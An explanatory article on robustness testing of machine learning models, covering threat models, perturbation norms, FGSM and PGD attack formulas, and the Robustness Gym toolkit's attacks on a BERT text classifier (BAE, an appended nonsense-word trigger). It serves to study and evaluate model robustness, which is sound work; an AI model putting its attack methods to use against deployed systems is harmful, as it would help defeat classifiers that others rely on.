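# Robustness testing of machine learning models: attack budgets, coverage and metrics

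## What a robustness test measures

Robustness testing of a machine learning model measures how far the model's accuracy, or its good behaviour more broadly, falls when its inputs change. Some changes happen by chance, such as rain on a camera lens or a typing error. Others come from an adversary who chooses them to cause errors. Software engineers used the term earlier, for tests that feed a program invalid inputs or put it under stress. ISO/IEC DIS 24029-3 (2025), a draft standard for neural networks, stays close to that older sense by defining robustness as a system's ability to keep up its level of performance in any circumstances. No test can try every circumstance, so the result depends heavily on which ones the tester picks.

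Developers usually measure a classifier by its test accuracy, the share of labelled examples held back from training that it labels correctly. Those examples normally come from the same source as the training data, so test accuracy predicts performance fairly well on more inputs from that source but poorly on altered ones. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, describe a network that correctly labelled 94.78% of the test images in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. Its accuracy fell to 0% when attack algorithms could shift each colour value by up to 8/255 of its range, a change that people often cannot see.

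The two numbers are compatible because accuracy is an average over inputs as they naturally occur. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) points out that a model with a good average can still do arbitrarily badly on any particular input. The CIFAR-10 network classified nearly every test image correctly but misclassified some other image very close to it.

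### Threat models and perturbations

The limit of 8/255 is part of a threat model, which states what an attacker wants, knows and can change. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a testing guide written after many published defences were found not to work, requires a threat model to be defined before any attack begins. Without one, a claim of robustness is either impossible to refute or trivially false, since an attacker with no limits could replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog.

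Attackers have different goals. Often any wrong label counts as success, but a targeted attack succeeds only if the model outputs a specific wrong label. A malware developer needs the detector to make one kind of error, which is classifying a malicious program as harmless.

NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classifies attacks by how much the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the whole system, including its architecture and training data. In a black-box attack, the attacker can at most send queries and read the outputs. Gray-box attacks fall in between. Black-box attackers are more realistic, but Carlini and colleagues write their guide for white-box tests only. They reason that a model that withstands an attacker with full knowledge also withstands one with less, while the reverse does not hold. They also cite Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, which says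 that a designer should never rely on the method staying secret.

NIST lists six attacker capabilities, including control of the training data and control of the model itself. In the tests relevant here, the attacker has only one, control of the inputs to the trained model. The change to an input is called a perturbation. If x is the original input and δ is the perturbation, the model receives x + δ. To limit δ, a tester needs a way to measure its size, and work on images mostly uses one of four norms.

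An image might have three grey pixels with brightness 100, 150 and 200 on the usual scale from 0 to 255. If an attacker changes them to 103, 150 and 196, the change is δ = (+3, 0, −4).

| Norm | What it measures | Size of δ |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | number of values changed | 2 |
| ℓ1 | sum of the changes, ignoring sign | 3 + 0 + 4 = 7 |
| ℓ2 | Euclidean length | √(9 + 0 + 16) = 5 |
| ℓ∞ | largest single change | 4 |

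A test's perturbation budget, written ε, is the largest perturbation size it allows. The changes that a given ε allows depend on the norm. If ε = 4 and the image has three pixels, then under ℓ∞ the attacker may change each pixel by up to four levels. Under ℓ1, the changes to the three pixels may total at most four levels. ℓ0 limits only the number of pixels changed, so the attacker may set all three to any value.

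Testers who set a small ε assume that a small change to an input doesn't change the correct answer. This is usually reasonable for photographs. In other fields, the size of the change may be the wrong thing to limit. Carlini and colleagues note that an attacker can change a malicious program as much as they like to disguise it, as long as it still does its damage.

### Robust accuracy and the search for failures

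Once the norm and ε are in place, a tester can say exactly what would count as a perfect score. Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model labels correctly under every allowed perturbation. *Adversarial Frontiers* and the CIFAR-10 study use the same definition. For a model f and test examples x with correct labels y:

R(ε) = share of pairs (x, y) with f(x + δ) = y for all δ such that ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

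One harmful δ is enough to lose the whole input. Researchers often write the same idea as a loss, a number L that grows with the model's error, and average the worst case over the test set:

average over (x, y) of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f(x + δ), y) ]

If L is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, this average is 1 − R(ε). Repeating the measurement at many values of ε gives a robustness curve, as *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) describes.

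Robustness is hard to verify because it must hold for all allowed inputs. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values. If each may move by up to eight levels in either direction, there are as many as 17 to the power of 3,072 altered images, a number with 3,780 digits. Nobody can check them all, so the tester runs an attack, a procedure that searches the allowed set for an input the model gets wrong.

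Suppose a model labels 950 of 1,000 images correctly and an attack finds harmful perturbations for 350 of those. The tester reports a robust accuracy of 60%. The 350 failures are certain, because anyone can feed the altered images to the model and watch it fail. About the other 600 the tester knows only that this attack found nothing. True robust accuracy may be 60%, or 20%, or zero, but it cannot be higher than 60%. Every figure that comes from attacks is an upper bound of this kind. (The 0% of the CIFAR-10 network is a special case: an upper bound of zero leaves no room below it.)

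An attack can fail because the model is robust, with few harmful inputs to find, or because the search is too weak to find the ones that exist. Uesato and colleagues define a model's "obscurity" to an attack as the gap between the true worst-case loss and the loss that the attack reaches. For one published defence, a filter that cleans images before classification, they measured 75% accuracy under the original style of evaluation and 0% under a stronger attack with the same limit on the perturbation.

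A robustness test has a search budget as well as a perturbation budget, ε. The search budget is the effort the tester may spend searching, counted in steps, model queries, attempts or computing time. It affects only how accurate the measurement is, whereas ε is part of what the tester is trying to measure. Papers use "budget" for both, so readers should check which one is meant.

In *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use "budget" to mean search effort, and they isolate its effect well by fixing the perturbation limit at an ℓ2 length of 0.25. They put a simple classifier on top of each of 42 pretrained image models and attacked them on up to 994 images. The attack was PGD, which takes small steps in the direction that increases the error and brings the image back within the limit after each step if necessary. They ran it with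 10 steps and again with 200. Of the images ViT-B/16 had classified correctly before the attack, it still got 60.1% right after 10 steps and 8.4% after 200. For DINO ViT-S/16, the figure was only 2.0 percentage points lower after 200 steps than after 10.

The short test did not rank the models properly, because their scores fell by different amounts under the longer search. Seventeen of the 42 models lost 20 points or more, and a model's score in the short test had almost no rank correlation (−0.006) with its later fall. Huang and colleagues did find a warning sign in the short test's records. Models on which ten steps were much more effective than one tended to have larger falls later, with a rank correlation of 0.811. This helps a tester decide where to spend more effort, but it does not replace the longer search. Even 200 steps may not be enough. When the researchers extended the attack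 to 500 steps on a subset of five models, it broke a further 27.9% of the surviving images in the group where one step had achieved little and many steps had achieved much.

Testers keep searches short to save computing time. Across the 42 models, the attack took 2.15 GPU-hours at 10 steps and 41.03 at 200. A real attacker with one target has no such need to save time, and Carlini and colleagues remark that few reasonable threat models would let someone compute 100 steps but not 1,000. They suggest doubling the number of steps and checking whether the attack succeeds more often; if it does, the search was too short. With black-box access, however, the model's owner can limit queries, so the search budget may properly belong to the threat model. The right limit is still hard to set. In 2019, Carlini and colleagues considered more than 100,000 queries per attack not unusual, whereas NIST now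 reports that recent methods typically need under 1,000.

In their draft's clause on adversarial robustness, ISO/IEC tell the tester to count misclassifications at a fixed maximum perturbation, and name both PGD and FGSM, a one-step attack, as suitable methods. They set no minimum search effort, so two laboratories could follow the clause exactly and report very different figures for the same model.

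Certification proves mathematically that no harmful perturbation exists within ε of a given input. The share of inputs with such a proof is a lower bound on robust accuracy, though in most cases the tester has only the upper bound from attacks. A separate standard, ISO/IEC 24029-2 (2023), covers these formal methods. The proofs hold only for the inputs examined. According to NIST, formal verification requires heavy computation, and randomized smoothing, which certifies a model using its predictions under noise, reduces accuracy.

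### Average case and worst case

In many robustness tests, the tester adds random noise or blurs the images and counts the errors, without searching for inputs that make the model fail. This average-case testing estimates how often a model will fail when its inputs are degraded in ordinary ways. A few hundred or a few thousand samples are often enough for a usable estimate.

Random testing is very bad at finding rare failures. Carlini and colleagues consider a system that fails once in a billion inputs and a tester who runs a million random trials. All the trials pass with probability (1 − 10⁻⁹)^1,000,000, or about 0.9990, so the tester has just under a 0.1% chance of seeing even one failure. To have a 95% chance, the tester would need roughly three billion trials.

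An attacker searches for inputs that make a model fail instead of drawing them at random, and may find a one-in-a-billion failure within a few steps. Carlini and colleagues argue that worst-case testing is worthwhile even where no attacker exists, because if someone deliberately trying to break a system cannot do it, bad luck is unlikely to do it either. The argument is good, but it applies only to the kinds of change the attacker was free to try, and its strength depends on how thoroughly the attacker searched.

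Measuring average performance can also be reasonable. If attacks are unlikely and errors would do little harm, a developer may reasonably refuse to give up any ordinary accuracy for protection against the worst case, and NIST describes a trade-off between the two as inherent. The ISO/IEC draft also describes a method from reliability engineering that falls between average-case and worst-case testing. Testers run simulations designed to produce rare events, use them to estimate the probability of a failure, and compare it with a limit they set beforehand. This gives an estimate rather than a guarantee, but it finds failures that a million ordinary trials would very probably miss.

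### Coverage and the tester's four choices

A robustness test covers only the attacks its threat model allows, however thorough the search. In 2022, according to US prosecutors cited by NIST, a man wearing wigs got fake driving licences past the face recognition service ID.me as part of a $2.5 million unemployment fraud. A test that limits the attacker to faint changes in pixel values would not include a wig. Carlini and colleagues accept that such small-perturbation threat models are narrow, but defend them on the grounds that a model that fails against tiny changes will almost certainly fail in realistic settings. They acknowledge that a model that passes may fail there too.

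Coverage is the set of threat models, kinds of change, budgets and groups of inputs that the tester tried, out of those that matter for the use in question. Deciding which ones matter is the hard part. ISO/IEC give the example of a speech recogniser for the German spoken in Germany. Its intended use includes background talk, a poor microphone and rare words but not Austrian German, though its users may well want to know what happens when an Austrian speaks to it. The draft requires testers to cover the intended domain as far as possible, and to try perturbations both singly and in meaningful combinations.

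Any robustness result depends on four choices: the kinds of test to run, the perturbation budget, the strength of the search, and the metric. The metric can matter more than it seems to. Suppose two attacks each make a model mislabel 30 of 100 images it had labelled correctly. The model's accuracy under each attack alone is 70%. Its robust accuracy is at most 70% if both attacks succeeded on the same 30 images, but at most 40% if they succeeded on entirely different ones. Only an image-by-image count, which Carlini and colleagues recommend, can distinguish these cases.

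## Robustness Gym: four kinds of test in one report

Robustness Gym is a toolkit for testing models that process text. Researchers at Stanford, Salesforce and the University of North Carolina released it in January 2021. It puts the results of different kinds of test side by side in one report. It therefore mainly helps testers choose which kinds of test to run, and is much less help in choosing a perturbation budget or deciding how hard to search.

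*Robustness Gym* (Goel, Rajani and colleagues, 2021) starts from three problems developers had with testing. They had many tests to choose from but little guidance on which to run next, so a team might not know whether to look for gender bias or for errors on long inputs. Most tools supported only one or two kinds of test, and a team that had learned one tool tended to keep to the tests it offered. Results were also scattered across several programs, with no common way to store, version or share them.

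On 22 September 2020, the researchers collected the model cards on Hugging Face, a website where people share trained models, to find out how often developers published results. A model card is a free-form page describing a model. Of 3,301 models, 2,133 had a card, but only 922 of the cards contained any text. Only 197 models, or 6.0%, had any evaluation information. This included ordinary accuracy figures, so the share with a robustness result was probably smaller. The count is evidence about 2020 only, but it explains why the toolkit's designers put so much work into generating reports automatically.

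### Four kinds of slice

Every test in Robustness Gym produces a slice, a named set of examples with its own score. Slices can reveal weaknesses that an average hides. Suppose a model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative gets 846 of 900 long reviews and 54 of 100 short ones right. Its accuracy is 90% overall and 94% on long reviews, but 54% on short ones, which is hardly better than guessing.

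Goel and colleagues sort the tests they found in existing tools and research into four kinds, and say that the list is not exhaustive.

- A subpopulation is a part of an existing dataset that the tester selects by some property. Their example is the set of reviews under 50 words in IMDB, a collection of film reviews. The inputs stay as they are.
- A transformation changes examples by a fixed procedure, for instance by replacing words with synonyms. Nobody searches for the change that does the most harm.
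- An attack looks for changes that make the model fail. In their example, adding the meaningless word "aaaabbbb" to the end of reviews makes a model misclassify them.
- An evaluation set is a separate dataset, which the tester either takes from earlier work or writes specially. A tester might write new film reviews in the style of a newspaper columnist.

The same change to the input can be a transformation or an attack, depending on how it was chosen. Adding "aaaabbbb" to every review is an attack if someone found the string by looking for one that fooled a particular model, but a tester who then applied it to a new model would be running a transformation. The difference matters when reading a score, because a transformation measures average-case performance under one kind of damage, whereas an attack is an attempt to find the worst case.

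Unlike subpopulations, transformations and attacks on text also assume that the original label is still correct for the altered sentence. Automatic word replacement can badly distort a sentence's meaning. In one example from the documentation of TextAttack, a library of attacks on language models and text classifiers, "the lord of the rings" becomes "the lordy of the piercings". Testers try to prevent this by limiting how much the meaning may change.

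### From dataset to report

Assigning an example to a slice often requires information that takes time to compute, such as the example's grammatical structure or the people and places it mentions. The toolkit's CachedOperation computes this information once and stores it alongside the example so that later tests can reuse it.

SliceBuilder then makes slices from the examples and the stored information. The Robustness Gym documentation shows a SliceBuilder that groups texts by length, with separate slices for very short texts, texts of roughly 8 to 12 words and the longest fifth. SliceBuilder also returns a table with a row for every example and a column for every slice, where 1 means the example belongs to the slice and 0 means it doesn't. An example can belong to several slices, and the table shows this overlap. SliceBuilder can use other libraries, including TextAttack, for attacks and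 transformations.

The tester then gathers the slices into a TestBench, whose version number goes up when someone adds slices. The TestBench records each slice's original dataset and the sequence of SliceBuilders that produced the slice, so another team can repeat the test without the original code. The toolkit then runs a model on every slice and prints a Robustness Report with one row per slice, which users can put in the appendix of a paper.

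Goel and colleagues intend this to be a cycle, called "contemplate, create, consolidate". A team considers what to test, builds the slices, saves and shares the results, and uses them to choose the next test. They also advise keeping old slices as regression tests, which software engineers rerun after each change to check that nothing has got worse.

### Choosing the next test

For the "contemplate" step, Goel and colleagues offer advice rather than an algorithm, and they say they have no complete solution. They suggest that the tester consider the task, the goal, the available resources and the results so far.

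A task often has known weak points. In natural language inference, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Earlier researchers had found that negation makes this harder, so sentences with "not" or "never" are a sensible place to start testing. The form of the task also limits which tests are possible. For example, a tester can select examples by how many words two texts share only if the task has two texts. Well-studied tasks have public evaluation sets, but Goel and colleagues warn that developers can end up tuning their models to them.

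To check generalisation, a tester can use datasets from other sources, or paraphrases that keep the meaning but change the wording. To check for bias, they can compare results on subpopulations that mention different groups of people, or swap the words that refer to those groups. If the concern is security, such as a spammer trying to get past an email filter, Robustness Gym recommends concentrating on attacks.

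A team may lack the resources for the tests its goal requires. Testing subpopulations takes little computation because the tester can run the model once on the whole dataset and reuse its predictions for every slice. Attacks may need a great deal of computation, and Goel and colleagues advise teams without much computing power to avoid them. This advice is practical, but if a small team with a security problem follows it, the team cannot find out how its model stands up to an adversary. A team that cannot easily get new data, such as patient records, can transform what it has. Writing a custom evaluation set takes many hours of work and often expert knowledge of the field.

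As results come in, testing should move from easy tests to hard ones, and from large slices to small ones. A team with a question-answering system might first compare long questions with short ones and only much later look at questions about the Beatles. It should also use tests that the whole field uses before designing its own, and search widely for weaknesses before studying the ones it has found. Searching widely has a statistical drawback that Goel and colleagues do not discuss, though it becomes important in their own study at Salesforce.

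### The report for BERT on SNLI

Goel and colleagues' main example is a report on a BERT model trained for natural language inference on the SNLI dataset. BERT is a language model from Google that researchers used very widely at the time. The rows below come from the version of the report they presented at the NAACL conference in June 2021, with the larger counts rounded.

| Slice | Kind | Examples | Accuracy |
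|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI, unaltered | evaluation set | 9,840 | 90.9% |
| Sentences share many words | subpopulation | 1,980 | 92.7% |
| Sentences share few words | subpopulation | 2,040 | 90.5% |
| Negation in the second sentence | subpopulation | 109 | 90.8% |
| Negation in the first sentence | subpopulation | 39 | 79.5% |
| Random edits ("easy data augmentation") | transformation | 9,840 | 82.3% |
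| Synonym substitution | transformation | 9,840 | 75.4% |
| Keyboard errors | transformation | 9,140 | 65.8% |
| BAE | attack | 2,920 | 80.3% |

Most of the subpopulations score within about three percentage points of the overall score, so a developer who tested only those would have concluded that BERT was steady on this task. The transformations lower the score much more, with typing errors alone reducing it by 25 points. The report's comparison of predicted and correct labels helps to explain this drop. Among the examples with typing errors, about a third are true contradictions, but BERT labelled 44% as contradictions, so misspelt words seem to make it more likely to predict that label.

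BERT also appears weaker when the first sentence contains negation, with 79.5% accuracy, but that is 31 correct out of only 39 examples, and a 95% confidence interval runs from about 64% to 89%. If BERT's true accuracy here were the usual 90.9%, it would still do this badly about 2% of the time. That would be fairly convincing evidence of a weakness if the tester had singled out this slice in advance. But the full report has nine subpopulations, and if they are independent, the chance that at least one would look this bad by luck is closer to 18%. The sensible next step would be to collect more sentences with negation, which a developer can do easily.

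BAE is the only attack in the report, and its score is the hardest to interpret. According to TextAttack's documentation, BAE ranks the words in a text by their importance to the model's decision, then replaces them one at a time with alternatives that a language model suggests. It accepts only replacements that keep the meaning of the text similar by an automatic measure. The model scored 80.3% under this attack and 65.8% with random typing errors, although one would expect a directed search to do more damage.

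Part of the explanation may be that BAE had to keep the meaning close to the original, while the typing errors were not held to that limit. The examples also differ. The attack slice has 2,920 examples, against 9,840 in the full set, and 58% of them are neutral, meaning the first sentence neither implies nor contradicts the second. In the full set, about a third are neutral. A random sample of that size would never be so unbalanced, so some step in building the slice must have favoured certain examples. Some of the gap between 90.9% and 80.3% may come from that selection rather than the attack.

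A reader of the report cannot settle this, because the row for BAE has the same columns as every other row, and none gives the similarity limit or the number of queries the attack could make to the model. For a subpopulation, the slice's name and size are nearly enough to understand the score, but an attack's score also depends on its perturbation and search budgets. Anyone who includes an attack in such a report should state both budgets next to the score, along with how they chose the examples.

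An attack searches for texts that fool a particular model, and its output is stored in the TestBench as a fixed slice. A developer who later runs a new model on that slice is testing only whether the texts that fooled the old model also fool the new one. The new model could easily pass and still fail against a fresh attack. The regression tests that Goel and colleagues recommend are therefore sound for subpopulations and evaluation sets, but misleading for attacks unless the team repeats the search each time.

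The rows also don't show how the failures overlap. If the three transformations covered the same examples, BERT could be right under all three on anywhere from 23.5% to 65.8% of them. The toolkit stores predictions by example, so a user could calculate the actual figure, but the standard report does not include it.

### Three hours at Salesforce

To see whether the toolkit was useful in practice, Goel and colleagues tried it on a commercial system, the sentiment classifier in Salesforce's Einstein product. The study was a three-hour online session with one member of the team that had built the classifier. Because guiding someone remotely is difficult, one of the researchers shared their screen and ran all the tests, using an ordinary laptop and with only black-box access to the model.

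The team had mostly relied on its own private validation data and was mainly concerned about bias against particular groups, so the session began with subpopulations containing words related to identity. On nine such words, the model did no worse than its average. The researchers and the team member then tested topics, and the model's performance fell by up to 18% on some of them. It fell by 6% under four transformations that imitated typing errors and paraphrases, and by 5% on a public sentiment dataset downloaded during the session. Goel and colleagues do not say whether these losses are relative or in percentage points.

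The session covered 172 subpopulations, four transformations and one outside dataset. Goel and colleagues report that performance fell significantly on 12 of the subpopulations and under all four transformations. VentureBeat counted 16 weak slices, presumably by adding the 12 subpopulations and four transformations. The team made its useful discovery in an area it had not been worried about, which is a good argument for testing broadly. Slices were evidently quick to build, at almost one a minute.

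The 12 weak subpopulations are less impressive when set against the 172 that the researchers tried. Imagine a model with no special weaknesses at all. A tester compares each slice with the model's average and flags it if chance alone would produce a score that low no more than 5% of the time. Across 172 slices, the expected number of false alarms is

172 × 0.05 = 8.6

So a tester should expect eight or nine slices to look weak by chance, even if the model has no weak slices. This is the multiple-comparisons problem, which arises whenever someone runs many tests and reports the ones that stand out. If the slices were independent, the chance of 12 or more weak-looking slices would be about 15%. Real slices overlap, since one review may mention several topics. Overlap leaves the expected number at 8.6 but makes unusually high and low counts more common.

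Salesforce's weak slices may not all be due to chance. Goel and colleagues describe no statistical test, so by "significantly" they may only mean that the drops were large. Whether chance could explain the drops depends more on the size of each slice than on the number of slices. If a model's true accuracy were 85% everywhere, it would score at least 18 points below that on a slice of 25 examples about once in 125 tries, so among 172 slices of that size, one or two would show such a drop by chance. On a slice of 200 examples, the same drop would be about seven standard deviations from the average, and chance would not be a serious explanation. Goel and colleagues do not list the sizes of the 12 slices.

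A tester can guard against false alarms in two ways. The first is to set a stricter threshold. The Bonferroni correction divides 5% by the number of slices, which gives 0.05/172, or about 0.03%, for each slice. This keeps the chance of even one false alarm below 5%, but the tester will miss many real weaknesses in small slices. The second way is to treat the first round as a search for candidates and test those again on new examples. Of the 8.6 false alarms expected in the first round, only about 0.4 would reappear in the second. This fits the advice to explore widely first and study the findings later, as long as the second stage uses new data.

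The losses under the four transformations are better evidence. There were only four transformations, all of them lowered performance, and the tester can compare each text with its own altered version.

After the session, the team member gave the toolkit the highest mark for ease of use and for how likely they were to adopt it. These scores might be generous, since the team member had just spent three hours with the designers. They also rated attacks five out of five for usefulness and praised them as a way to look for vulnerabilities, although the description of the session includes no attack. The Einstein system may have been quite vulnerable to a determined adversary, and these tests would not have revealed it.

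### Entity linking and summarisation

Goel and colleagues also used Robustness Gym to compare existing systems on two tasks. The first was named entity linking, which means matching a name in a text to the right Wikipedia article. In the sentence "She drove a Lincoln to Lincoln", a good system links the first name to the car maker and the second to the city in Nebraska. The comparison included commercial services from Google, Microsoft and Amazon and three academic systems. Amazon's service finds names but does not link them, so the researchers added a simple matching rule.

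On 100,000 mentions from Wikipedia, every system did much better with famous subjects than with obscure ones. Overall, Bootleg, an academic system, was 12 points ahead of Microsoft, which was more than 16 ahead of the other two commercial services. For the most popular names, however, Google beat Microsoft by over 11 points. A customer who looked only at the overall ranking might therefore choose the wrong service for a news site that mostly covers celebrities.

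Robustness Gym also tested the systems on a second dataset, AIDA, where a crude rule that always picks the most popular candidate beat all three commercial services by 1.7 points. Capitalization mattered a great deal for two of the services. Google scored 54.1% on sentences where all the names had capitals and 38.2% where none did, and Microsoft scored 66.0% and 35.7%. Amazon's score hardly changed. Many people leave out capitals in search queries and messages, so this is a realistic weakness, and developers would be unlikely to notice it in well-edited test data.

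Goel and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of slices may partly explain why Bootleg appeared the most robust. The Wikipedia slices came from the paper that introduced Bootleg, and Christopher Ré worked on both that paper and Robustness Gym. Bootleg also came first on AIDA, which supports the ranking. Still, whoever defines the slices influences which system wins, much as the choice of norm can favour one image classifier over another.

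The second comparison covered seven models that summarise news articles. The researchers scored them with ROUGE-1, a measure of how many words a model's summary shares with one written by a person. All seven scored lowest where the human summary left out most of the article. They also scored poorly where the human writer had rephrased heavily. On those articles, T5, a neural network that writes its own sentences, and a baseline that copies the article's first three sentences each scored nine points below their overall score.

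Goel and colleagues were surprised that such different methods had such similar weaknesses, and suggested that ROUGE might be failing to detect real differences. The way they built the slices makes this quite likely. They measured rephrasing by the share of words or phrases in the human summary that do not appear in the article, which is itself a ROUGE calculation. If 40% of the words in the human summary are missing from the article, a summary that uses only the article's words can match at most 60% of the human summary's words, however good it is. Any model that stays close to the article's wording will therefore score poorly on this slice. When a tester uses the same measure to select examples and to score them, some of the drop in score may come from how the examples were selected.

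### Other toolkits and their upkeep

Most other robustness toolkits cover fewer kinds of test in more depth. *CheckList* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) tests specific behaviours, an idea taken from software engineering. A user writes a template such as "This is a good ___", and the program fills in the blank to produce hundreds of sentences. Some tests have a known correct answer. Others check that the prediction stays the same after a harmless change, such as a typing error, or moves in the right direction after a change in meaning. For example, adding "I hated it" to a film review should not make the model more confident that the review is positive. CheckList reports a failure rate for each behaviour.

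TextAttack breaks every attack on text into four parts. A goal function defines what counts as success, and constraints rule out changes that go too far. A transformation generates possible changes, and a search method selects among them. These parts cover most of the information missing from the BAE row in the Robustness Gym report. TextAttack's developers warn users not to compare its ready-made attacks directly, because their constraints differ and one attack may succeed more often simply because its constraints are looser.

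The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, which IBM started and later donated to the Linux Foundation, covers the widest range of threats. IBM Research's *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox* page lists attacks that alter inputs, tamper with training data, steal a model through queries or extract private information about the training data. Only those that alter inputs are robustness tests in the sense used here. The comparison below also includes TextFlint for text, Foolbox mainly for images, and RGRecSys, which applies the ideas of Robustness Gym to recommender systems.

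| Toolkit | Type of model | What it organises |
|---|---|---|
| CheckList | text | tests of specific behaviours, from templates and simple changes |
| TextAttack | text | attacks, in four interchangeable parts; also transformations |
| TextFlint | text | transformations, subpopulations and attacks for many language tasks |
| Foolbox | mainly images | attacks that look for small perturbations under a chosen norm |
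| Adversarial Robustness Toolbox | many types of data | attacks on inputs, training data, models and privacy, with defences |
| RGRecSys | recommender systems | subpopulations, transformations, attacks and changes in the data |

The toolkits are largely complementary. A team worried about adversaries would do better with TextAttack or the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, where it can directly control an attack's limits and search method. Robustness Gym is better designed for getting a general picture of where a text model is weak.

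Robustness Gym's developers appear to have stopped work on it. The latest release in Safety CLI's package record, *Robustnessgym*, is version 0.1.3 from 30 September 2021, although the Robustness Gym documentation still describes the project as under active development. The developers had extended it to images, video and time series by the time of the later project description in Ecosyste.ms' *Robustness Gym* entry, where the example uses a component named DevBench instead of the earlier TestBench. Some of the 2021 paper's code will probably not work today. CheckList has seen little activity either. Its code last changed in January 2024, according to Ecosyste.ms' *Beyond Accuracy* entry, which was last updated in April 2025.

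TextAttack is better maintained. Its developers published version 0.3.11 on 14 August 2026. *TextAttack* (2020), the paper that introduced it, described 16 attacks, and the documentation now lists 21. Users can also now alter the prompts they give to large language models and compare the answers, but this feature only applies a set of transformations and does not search for failures.

Beam (2026), an automated tracker of open-source projects, classed the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox as "dying" in May 2026, six months after the last change to its code. People still use it, though. pepy.tech's *adversarial-robustness-toolbox* page showed 27,716 downloads over 30 days in June 2026, most of them probably of version 1.20.1 from July 2025, which accounted for 63% of downloads that quarter. The number of users is much smaller, because automated systems that reinstall software for every test run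 inflate download counts.

An unmaintained toolkit can still score a model correctly on subpopulations, since selecting short reviews works the same way in 2026 as it did in 2021. Its attacks become outdated sooner because researchers keep finding stronger ones. A model that withstands a library's 2021 attacks may fail against methods the library never included.

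## Why testing with FGSM alone gives weak assurance

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) dates from 2014, and testers still use it widely. It has the smallest search budget a gradient attack can have, because it computes one gradient and takes one step. Some models have kept above 90% accuracy against FGSM but fallen to 0% against a longer search with the same perturbation budget.

### One step along the gradient

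Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, derived FGSM by treating the loss L as a straight-line function of the input. The gradient g lists how fast the loss rises as each input value increases. For a small change δ to an input with n values,

L(f(x + δ), y) ≈ L(f(x), y) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ

Under the ℓ∞ norm, each δᵢ can take any value from −ε to ε, whatever the others do. The attacker therefore makes every term as large as possible by giving δᵢ the full size ε and the same sign as gᵢ:

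δ = ε · sign(g)

The predicted rise in the loss is ε times the sum of the absolute slopes, or ε‖g‖₁. If three pixels have slopes of 0.05, −0.01 and 0.002 per grey level and ε is 4, FGSM changes them by +4, −4 and +4, and the predicted rise is 4 × 0.062 = 0.248. The third pixel contributes only 0.008 of that rise, but FGSM moves it as far as the first because the ℓ∞ budget limits each pixel's change separately.

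For a linear model, this calculation is exact. Logistic regression, the simplest case, computes a score w·x + b from weights w and picks one class if the score is positive and the other if it is negative. The most harmful ℓ∞ change moves the score towards the wrong side by exactly

ε‖w‖₁ = ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|)

For a linear binary classifier, FGSM shifts the score towards the wrong class by the largest amount an L∞ budget allows. A correctly classified input is robust if its score is further than that from zero, so FGSM gives the model's true robust accuracy for that budget.

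The shift in the score grows with the number of input values, although no single value moves by more than ε. In a 784-pixel image with weights of average size 0.05, an ε of 0.25 shifts the score by 0.25 × 784 × 0.05 = 9.8. This would change a score of 5 to −4.8, turning over 99% confidence in the right class into over 99% confidence in the wrong one. Goodfellow and colleagues saw this happen with a logistic regression model that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s. With pixel values from 0 to 1, an ε of 0.25 raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%.

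They argued that neural networks are also close enough to linear for one step to work, and their results supported this. On the MNIST dataset of handwritten digits, a network misclassified 89.4% of the FGSM images at the same ε. But *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) disputes the explanation. Many networks are made up of a large number of linear pieces, and the path from an image to its FGSM version crossed many of these pieces, and more than paths in random directions did. This rules out a strictly linear loss around the image, though one step could still be effective if neighbouring pieces have similar slopes. FGSM fails when the slope of the loss at x poorly predicts the loss at a distance of ε.

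### Small steps and several starts

PGD, or projected gradient descent, measures the slope again after each small step. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard attack for testing defences. For an ℓ∞ limit, its update rule is

δ ← clip(δ + α · sign(∇L(f(x + δ), y)), −ε, ε)

Here α is the step size, and "clip" sets any value below −ε to −ε and any value above ε to ε. The search usually starts from a random point in the allowed region. A restart repeats the search from another random point, and the input counts as broken if any run succeeds.

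An example with a single input value shows what steps and restarts each contribute. Let the margin m be the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class, so that a negative margin is an error. Suppose that

m(δ) = 0.5 − 0.2δ + 0.9δ³, for δ between −1 and 1

The attacker wants to lower the margin, whose slope is −0.2 + 2.7δ². At δ = 0 the slope is −0.2, so increasing δ appears to help.

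| Search | Where it ends | Margin there |
|---|---|---|
| no attack | δ = 0 | 0.5 |
| FGSM from 0 | δ = +1 | 1.2 |
| small steps from 0 | near δ = 0.27 | about 0.46 |
| small steps from any start below −0.27 | δ = −1 | −0.2, an error |

FGSM steps from 0 to +1, where the margin is larger than at the start, because the slope changes sign on the way. An attack that takes small steps from 0 stops near 0.27, in a shallow dip where the slope is zero. More steps would not help, since the error is on the other side of 0. A search that starts to the left of −0.27 finds the error, because the margin falls steadily as the search moves towards −1.

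A uniform random start lands below −0.27 with probability (1 − 0.27)/2, or about 36%. Five independent starts all miss with probability 0.64⁵, so at least one finds the error about 90% of the time. Without the gradient steps, five random guesses would hit an error only about 20% of the time, because errors occur only where δ is below about −0.91, which is 4.4% of the range.

A real image has thousands of dimensions, and nobody knows in advance what share of starting points leads to an error. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starts on each of several images. The searches ended in many different places but at very similar losses, which suggests that a single start is often nearly as good as many. But restarts can still matter, as their MNIST results show. A network they had trained to resist attacks was 95.6% accurate under FGSM and 93.2% accurate under 40 steps of PGD. Its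 accuracy fell to 90.4% with 20 restarts of 40 steps, and to 89.3% with 20 restarts of 100 steps.

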